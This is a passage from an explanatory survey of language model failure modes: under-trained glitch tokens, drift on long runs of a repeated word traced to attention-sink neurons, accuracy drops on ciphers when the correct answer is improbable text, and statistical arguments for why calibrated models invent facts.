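GPT-NeoX has very few problem tokens, while OLMo, with practically the same tokeniser but different training data, has almost 18 times as many. A mismatch between tokeniser and training text should produce such a difference, but the two models also applied weight decay differently, which may have contributed. The model itself matters too. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed problem tokens and Gemma 7B only 800. Oddly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed problem in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

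For closed models, Land and Bartolo could only ask the model to repeat strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many strings that were under-trained in open models with the same tokeniser, such as "useRalative". GPT-4o has a new tokeniser and new problem strings, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on a few strings, but Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokeniser, failed on none of them. So the problem strings change when the tokeniser does, as the explanation predicts.

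### Glitch tokens in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5's weights are secret, but OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, in 2025. Its documentation, *gpt-oss*, describes a tokeniser that extends GPT-4o's. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an online article from September 2025, searched the open model's vectors for suspicious tokens and tried them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. If that translation is right, the model had learned roughly what the word means but couldn't write it.

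In gpt-oss, however, many of the oddest tokens, such as phrases from Chinese gambling sites, have unusually long vectors rather than short ones. One reader of the article objected that many factors affect a vector's length and that only further experiments could show what the length means.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7. The models had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and 12–20% of tokens failed at least one test. Spelling and counting can go wrong for other reasons, but 7–10% of tokens failed even the repetition test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11,733 tokens failed it, compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo had confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Most of this difference is probably because Tang and colleagues counted every inexact repetition, while Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that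 the model practically never produced.

One of their examples is "fortawesome", a single token. A model described it as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the user wrote "fort awesome". Their repair leaves the text and the model unchanged and replaces the token with smaller tokens that spell the same string. They searched for the split that worked best for each token, then checked it with differently worded prompts. The repair fixed 85% of all the problem tokens, and 82% of those that models had failed to repeat. A simpler repair, which undoes only the last merge that formed the token, fixed about 40% in the three models where they tried it.

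Removing the merge rules that form glitch tokens from the tokeniser would be a cruder solution, and it also breaks normal tokens. In Qwen3.8, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without that rule, the model could no longer handle "Infrastructure".

Since only the tokens change, the repair is good evidence that the problem lies with the original token. The claim that too little training caused the problem still depends on the training counts and the comparisons between models, not on the repair.

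Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but neither example is clearly a glitch token. The GPT-6 example is a user's report of an endless loop, which can have other causes. The Opus 5 example comes from *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a July 2026 forum post. The phrase "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, made Claude write long unrelated passages, including invented conversations. Those words are far too common to be under-trained. The post suggests instead that Claude was behaving like a base model and continuing what looked like an unfinished document.

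Austin's Nerdy Things' *Claude Opus 5 dangling document effect* (2026) compared two explanations, that the model was continuing the user's message and that hidden text from the chat software was leaking into the reply. The test message ended in "layout: post", and the replies continued the last word into "post_id" and "post_title". Leaked text wouldn't depend on the user's last word, so the model was evidently continuing the message.

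### A word repeated too often

A long run of one ordinary word can also derail a model. If a prompt repeats "poem" hundreds of times and asks for more, the model may start writing about something else. Researchers first saw this drift in ChatGPT, and Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later worked out an explanation using open models in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

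Their explanation starts with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention although they carry little information. The sink is usually the first token in the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. Each head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. The first token, often just a marker for the start of the text, is a harmless place for it.

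Yona and colleagues found that when "the" was repeated many times, each repetition received about as much attention in the middle layers of Llama 2 as the first token of a normal sentence. The model seemed to be treating the repetitions as first tokens, so they examined how it detects a first token.

Llama 2 does this in two stages. In the first attention layer, a token's query and key are almost at right angles, so their dot product is near zero and each position attends more to other tokens than to its own. The first token can attend only to itself, because the mask hides everything after it, so its output is a copy of its own value vector instead of a mixture. This difference is clear enough that a single neuron in the following feed-forward network separates first tokens from all others.

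In the next layer, two other neurons respond to the mark. A neuron here is one of the numbers between the two matrix multiplications of a feed-forward network. When it is large, it adds a fixed pattern to the vector at that position. These two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, add very large values, and the enlarged vector then attracts attention in later layers.

### Why a long run looks like a first token

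Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. At the last copy, the first attention layer outputs a weighted average of the value vectors so far. The copies all have the same value vector $v$, because the model adds information about position only to queries and keys. If $\alpha_j$ is the weight on the ordinary token $j$, and $A$ is the sum of these weights, the output is

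$$\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j+(1-A)\,v$$

A token on its own would give exactly $v$. The two outputs differ only because of the weight $A$ that remains on the ordinary tokens, and this shrinks as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues show that the difference is at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is a constant that limits how strongly the layer can prefer one token to another. If the layer weighted all tokens equally, ten ordinary tokens would hold half the weight after 10 repetitions and 1% after 990. Llama 2's first layer prefers other tokens to copies of the same one, so it should need more repetitions than that.

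Their Theorem 4.1 extends this to the whole network. As the run of repeated tokens grows, the vector at its last position approaches the one the model would compute for the token alone. The next-token probabilities then approach those for a text containing only that token. The request to keep repeating it eventually has no influence, which helps explain the drift.

The theorem doesn't give the number of repetitions needed. In Llama 2, after 500 repetitions of words such as "cat" and "dog", the first layer's output was already close to its output for a single token. Sinks appeared with 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

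*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) similarly found that almost no attention heads in Llama 2 gave the first token more than 30% of their attention when the sequence was uniform, while 83–90% did when it had patterns of distinct tokens. Apparently the first token stops standing out when everything after it is identical.

### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues tested the role of the sink neurons by ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see whether a behaviour depends on it. They listed the neurons that added most to the start marker's vector, then set these candidates to zero and gave the model words repeated 1,200 times. With the right neurons off, the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words became much smaller. The same neurons therefore enlarge both, which similar attention patterns alone couldn't have shown.

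Leaving the neurons off would also remove the normal sink, which earlier research had found to be important for fluent text. The repair therefore leaves the first position alone and, at every later position, sets each neuron to its value at the second token, where it is normally inactive. This prevents a repeated word from becoming a sink while still allowing the first token to become one.

The patched models no longer drifted in the published examples. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on each of the five, and Llama 1 lost 1.8 on one of them, a test of truthfulness. These losses are small, though perhaps not quite "negligible", the word Yona and colleagues use. The larger weakness is that they show the repair working on a handful of examples and give no success rate.

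The words "another", "bit" and "dust" never became sinks in Llama 2, however often they occurred in the test. This also doesn't fit the theorem, which implies that they should eventually look like first tokens. Perhaps they need longer runs, or something else in the model interferes.

### How far the explanations reach

Yona and colleagues studied attention sinks in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They found sink neurons in all four, but they found the particular behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama 2. The other three models must mark the first token in some other way.

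Later work supports the enlargement stage. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces sinks to one layer where the first token's vector suddenly grows. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that over 98% of the vocabulary showed the same growth when placed first in seven Llama and Qwen models. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had hardly moved from their starting values, so barely trained tokens can apparently fail to trigger the growth.

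But Sun and colleagues also found that sinks don't require enlarged vectors. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. An extra normalisation step cut the largest value in the vectors from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar separation in newer attention designs. In models where sinks don't depend on enlarged vectors, patching the neurons that enlarge them might not stop the drift.

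Attention sinks don't account for every problem with repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five small Llama and Qwen models that miscounted identical words in a list. Their attention was spread over the list almost exactly as in a condition where they counted correctly, so a collapse of attention couldn't be the reason.

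The evidence on glitch tokens comes from many models and includes counts from real training data, but none of these studies trained the same model with and without the missing strings, as the Pythia team did with pronouns. The explanation for repeated words is supported by a proof and by direct interventions in the network, but the evidence covers far fewer models. In this explanation, the network's design also contributes to the failure, because the drift depends on how attention averages its inputs.

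Outsiders can search closed models for glitch tokens by prompting them, as Land and Bartolo did, but they can't switch off neurons. The theorem should apply to any closed model that uses standard attention, masks later tokens and adds position only to queries and keys. It would guarantee that a long enough run outweighs the rest of the prompt, but the necessary length might exceed the model's context window. ChatGPT showed the same symptom as the open models, but only OpenAI could check whether sink neurons caused it.

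## Simple tasks that fail when the right answer is unusual text

Researchers noticed most of the failures described so far before looking for an explanation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead used the way language models are trained to predict which simple tasks would cause trouble, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those tasks.

One of the tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A few lines of code can decode any such message perfectly. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of sentences made of jumbled words.

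### Predictions from the training task

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach (from *telos*, Greek for "goal"). They identify the problem a system developed to solve, then look for traces of that problem when people use the system for something else. They compare this to explaining back pain, which is hard to understand without knowing that mammals' bodies evolved for walking on four legs and that walking on two strains the spine. For a language model, the original problem is predicting the next token of internet text with a transformer. They left post-training out of the analysis, reasoning that pre-training is much longer and so probably shapes a model more.

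"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task has a single correct answer that doesn't depend on probability. The model should also do worse on tasks that are rare in the training text than on equally complex common ones. Improbable text in the question should also lower accuracy, but less than improbable text in the answer.

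The argument for the first prediction uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect weighing two things:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor, the prior, is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input. The factor before it, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits that output. Only one plaintext fits a given cipher message, so a perfect estimate of the likelihood would be zero for all the others, and the prior wouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, so some wrong answers keep a small likelihood, and a large enough prior can make one of them score higher than the right answer.

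One test sentence read, once decoded, "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". The cipher was rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose that the model considers only these two words, and that at this point in the sentence "own" has a prior of 0.2 and "owl" a prior of 0.0002. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The result then depends on how often the model confuses the two cipher words:

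| Cipher word | Correct answer | Chance of confusion | Likelihood × prior for "owl" | Likelihood × prior for "own" | Probability of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bjy | owl | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 91% |
| bjy | owl | 0.01 | 0.000198 | 0.002 | 9% |
| bja | own | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 0.198 | over 99.9% |

A 1% confusion rate is enough to make "own" the most likely output when the right answer is "owl", and greedy decoding would then choose "own" every time. The same rate does almost no harm when the right answer is "own", so a test that used only ordinary sentences would not reveal the problem.

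McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that the model has to solve, a level of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr called computational. They leave open how the network solves it, and they don't claim that it actually calculates a prior and a likelihood.

The other two predictions concern how well the model estimates the likelihood. A model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the likelihood poorly, so the prior will have more influence. Rare inputs should cause less trouble because networks usually handle new examples of a familiar task well.

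### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong

The study tested the June 2023 versions of the two models on eleven tasks, at temperature 0. The prompts described the task and gave one example where it might be unclear. For the tasks on whole sentences, the researchers took likely sentences from a news site. To make less likely ones, they had another language model replace some words with improbable words that had the same number of letters and tokens. They then shuffled the words in these sentences to get the least likely set, which included sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

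GPT-4's accuracy varied as follows:

| What differed | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Answer | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Answer | Form a word from the first letters of other words | 76% | 67% |
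| Task | Translate English into a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Form a word from first letters or from second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Calculate 9/5 x + 32 or 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Question | Encode a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

Pig Latin is a children's word game that moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. The formula 9/5 x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many worked examples of it, while 7/5 x + 31 has no particular use.

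GPT-4 decoded 82% of the cipher messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. These differences are hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and below 3% on all the others. However, it did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in a large sample of web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

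Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. This also allows an unusually clean comparison between producing English and producing cipher text. With the likely sentences, GPT-4 got 51% right when the output was English and 21% when it was cipher text.

Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting words alphabetically. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy, so reversing an order isn't a problem in itself.

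The models' errors are further evidence that they favor probable text. When the researchers replaced one word of a normal sentence with a similar but implausible one, both models gave the original word more often than the implausible one, which was the correct answer. For a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 produced the opening of "To be or not to be". If a model can hardly decode the cipher, the likelihood is almost the same for every output, so it should produce text with a high prior, such as a famous quotation.

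In other errors, the model replaces the correct word with a rarer one. When GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 message that began "This decision was influenced", it wrote "This decryption was engineered", though "decryption" is much rarer than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which used words like "cipher" and so made related words more likely. How likely the model is to produce a word therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, which makes particular errors harder to predict.

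Improbable questions had a much smaller effect than improbable answers, as predicted. GPT-4 showed no significant effect for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and the direction of the effect varied for counting. The large exception was the birthdays of public figures, where accuracy ranged from 99% for the most frequently mentioned people to 23% for the least. No rule can derive a birthday from a name, so the model must have learned each one.

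The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer affected accuracy for nearly every combination of model and task, though Gemini couldn't decode the ciphers at all. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

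### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test for the theory because it was a reasoning model, and next-token prediction was no longer the only important influence on it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave several of the same tasks to the preview version released that September.

The model did much better overall, but the probability of the answer still mattered. When decoding ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely ones. It also tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer.

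For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded likely sentences about equally well whether the cipher used the common shift of 13 or the rare shift of 12, but it did worse at 12 when the sentences were less likely. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the second-letter acronyms, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. Apparently it could often make up for an unfamiliar task by reasoning for longer.

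McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect o1. It might influence how o1 writes each step, as in earlier models, or which line of reasoning o1 chooses, if one leads to a more plausible answer. The researchers couldn't check either possibility because OpenAI showed users only the length of the model's reasoning.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) also found evidence of a prior in small models without this kind of reasoning training. They gave two Gemma 3 models and a Llama 3.2 model random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but all three models clearly preferred some shifts. The larger Gemma model strongly favoured one shift, possibly because Caesar used a shift of 3. However, the Gemma models mostly preferred low numbers,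 so part of the effect could be that small numbers are common in text.

These results are no reason to expect a leading model of late 2026 to fail at rot-13. Such models are far more capable than o1, and those that can run code can use a short program to apply the cipher. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. If the best models are still biased toward likely text, the o1 results suggest looking for that bias in harder tasks and in how long the models reason.

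### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Tokenisation is an alternative explanation, since ciphers, Pig Latin and acronyms all require a model to work with individual letters, but it receives letters only as parts of tokens. It is also the usual explanation for why many models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's.

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround that casts doubt on this explanation. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. It could do this only if it had already learned the word's spelling. McCoy and colleagues tested this more widely by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. These results support Boman's point that tokenisation doesn't destroy information about spelling.

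That information may still be harder to use than letters given directly in the input, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, so tokenisation could lower a model's scores on all letter tasks. But it doesn't explain why the same model does so much better when the answer is a likely sentence, especially since the replacement words had the same number of tokens as the originals. Also, reversing a sentence and swapping articles only involve moving whole words, so the model doesn't need to know their letters.

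Letter counting seems to be mostly a different problem, so miscounting the letters in "strawberry" isn't a good example of failure on rare text. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested a range of models on a large number of words and found that errors depended on how complex the count was and were unrelated to how common the word or its tokens were in training data.

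The frequency of the *answer* could still matter. When GPT-4 counted the words in lists of up to 100, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70). To separate the effects of frequency and size, McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with less common ones just above and below them, and the models were more accurate when the correct count was a common number. Words with two r's are also more common than words with three, which may have made "2" a more likely answer for "strawberry", but these experiments didn't test that.

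### Memorised examples and slips in reasoning

A model may also fail because it remembers examples instead of learning a method. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using three open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth.

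For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the gap in multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points when the prompt contained two solved examples. Its average accuracy was only 35.9%. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the problems were ranked by how often the first number and the correct answer appear near each other. Addition was much easier, with an average accuracy of 88.2% and a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers in these tests appear millions of times in the Pile.

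These are correlations, and part of the gap could arise because small and round numbers are both more common in text and easier to multiply. Still, GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, and size can hardly explain that.

Memorisation probably contributes to the cipher results as well. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first, second and third letters of a word only when the text was English and the shift was 3. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorised English words together with their Caesar-cipher versions. McCoy and colleagues similarly suspect that GPT-4 had learned the rot-13 forms of particular words instead of the general rule.

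A third rival explanation is that models follow the rule but make more mistakes when it takes more steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) set out to distinguish between these explanations by having GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single words one letter at a time, across all 25 shifts. Every word had seven letters and exactly two tokens, and the words ranged from common ones like "shrines" to nonsense like "xcbrouw".

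Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and all of them appeared:

- If slips in reasoning are to blame, accuracy should fall with the number of steps. It did fall as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and recovered towards 25, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two directions.
- Memorisation should help most with the most common shift. Accuracy jumped at 13, although that shift needs the most steps.
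- If the prior matters, likely answers should be easier. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely.

In a statistical model that included all three factors, each had a significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy. The other two factors are therefore also real causes, but they don't account for the effect of the prior.

The clearest evidence for the prior comes from cases where GPT-4's final answer didn't match the letters it had just written. With a shift of 4, it got at least one letter wrong in 74 of the 100 most likely words, but still gave the correct word in 34 of those cases. For the least likely words, it gave the correct word in only 1 of 79 such cases. When it had decoded every letter correctly, it still gave the wrong word for 14 of 21 unlikely words, compared with 7 of 26 likely ones. At that stage it only had to join the letters, so neither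 the number of steps nor the tokenisation of the cipher text can easily explain the difference.

GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used sequences of numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Using numbers also removes the bias toward familiar words, but Prabhakar and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement came from that.

### How much of this is due to next-token prediction

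McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its cipher scores considerably, but the scores still differed between likely and unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks. People also sometimes misread an implausible sentence as a plausible one, but the researchers expect probability to affect people less in tasks like these.

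A more important limit is that the experiments don't show that autoregression, the left-to-right token prediction named in the title, causes the errors. The journal version concedes that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. A model trained to fill in missing words might therefore well make the same errors.

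The evidence for the broader explanation is fairly strong. The theory predicted the direction of the effects, the kinds of mistakes and which effect would be weakest, and the controls rule out the simplest alternatives. But the researchers had no access to the training text of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they estimated frequencies from public collections of text. They tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but these scored 0% on most of the tasks. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text with many more examples of rot-2, and check whether that model becomes as accurate on rot-2 as on rot-13.

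## Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong answer.

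Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. In this case, the model had probably never seen the date, or had seen it too rarely to learn it. GPT-4's trouble with the birthdays of little-known people fits this explanation too. But not knowing the date doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong one instead of answering "I don't know".

### Why matching the training text leads to invention

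*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical explanation for invented facts. It considers arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as whether somebody named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so whether 572 is less than 120,523 is not an arbitrary fact.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend this to text. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average.

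If one in five lunch reports in the training text describes a lunch that appears nowhere else, then about one in five *new* reports should describe a lunch that isn't in the training text, according to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model must give about a fifth of its probability to such lunches. It can't distinguish the ones that happened from the vastly larger number that didn't, so nearly all the reports it generates about them are false.

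The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that, given the training text, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This last assumption fails for people with regular habits. If Alexa Wilkins eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and invent less.

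The proof doesn't use any property of the transformer, so it applies to other architectures too, and it would still hold with cleaner data. It doesn't depend on generating text from left to right either, because training on next tokens has the same optimum as training on whole documents. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a real transformer, with limited computation, might still start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully.

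### Writing true statements and recognising them

The 2025 paper generalises the argument to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". Its main idea is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will write some invalid ones.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random picks from $E$. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of errors in the text that the model generates, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

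$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. In the first, the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, so its share of the generated text is at least twice its share of the test. In the second, the model rejects true statements. If these make up a share $P$ of real text, they make up $P/2$ of the test. A calibrated model also puts a total probability of about $P$ on statements below the threshold. The rejected true statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be on false statements.

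As an example of the formula, suppose a model that can't answer "I don't know" gives each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The model is therefore used to classify every date as invalid, which is wrong for all the valid statements, half the test. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

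Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling all probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. They show that $\delta$ is exactly how fast the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum.

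### If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once

A real model has seen some birthdays and not others. For this case, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$.

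The bound requires that each question has one correct answer that can be written only one way, and that other facts give no clue to that answer. The training data must contain no errors, though they may include "I don't know". Users' questions must also follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues admit that this last condition is unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it isn't met.

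"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's formula guarantees a lower minimum. With 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the minimum is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. For 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees nothing. A matching upper bound shows that a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so for large datasets the share of facts that appear exactly once is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

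This 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If half the people in the data appeared once and the other half nine times, the singleton rate would be only 10%. The errors also don't have to involve the people who appeared once. A model could memorise all of their birthdays and still make these errors on people who never appeared, because the singleton rate only estimates how many people are missing from the data.

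### What calibration and abstaining change

The claim in the first paper's title that language models "must hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial exception, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. In the birthday example, a model that always answered "I don't know" would have a $\delta$ of 1, so the formula would allow an error rate of zero.

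The theorem explains why a base model invents facts, but it doesn't show that an assistant has to. Post-training can teach an assistant to abstain far more often than people do in its training text. Adding "I don't know" to the pre-training data isn't enough, because a calibrated model will give that answer about as often as people do in the data and still guess the rest of the time.

GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that loses calibration may become too sure of its wrong answers rather than more careful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions with misleading or buried evidence. The models stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). An alternative way of scoring lowers that share to about half.

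It is also uncertain how well the assumption fits real base models. The GPT-4 results concern the probabilities of the answer letters A to D, but Kalai and Vempala's argument requires calibration over whole facts, each of which a model can phrase in many ways. They acknowledge that this may be impossible to measure in practice. Calibration over single tokens is a poor substitute. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense, but they rarely hallucinated because most of their output was gibberish.

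Small controlled experiments support the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. They then deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This is good evidence that calibration causes some of the errors, at least in models simple enough for researchers to control every fact.

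A different objection is that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a "fact" merely as a statement that can occur in the source text, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is a correct new discovery. Real training text also contains errors, but the theorem deliberately leaves out the separate problem of models repeating them.

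### Rare facts in real training text

In practice, facts differ in how often they appear in training data, rather than being simply seen or unseen. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared the counts from several open text collections with the answers of models trained on those collections.

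The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The models always took the most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the errors. The document counts are rough, because when the researchers read 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

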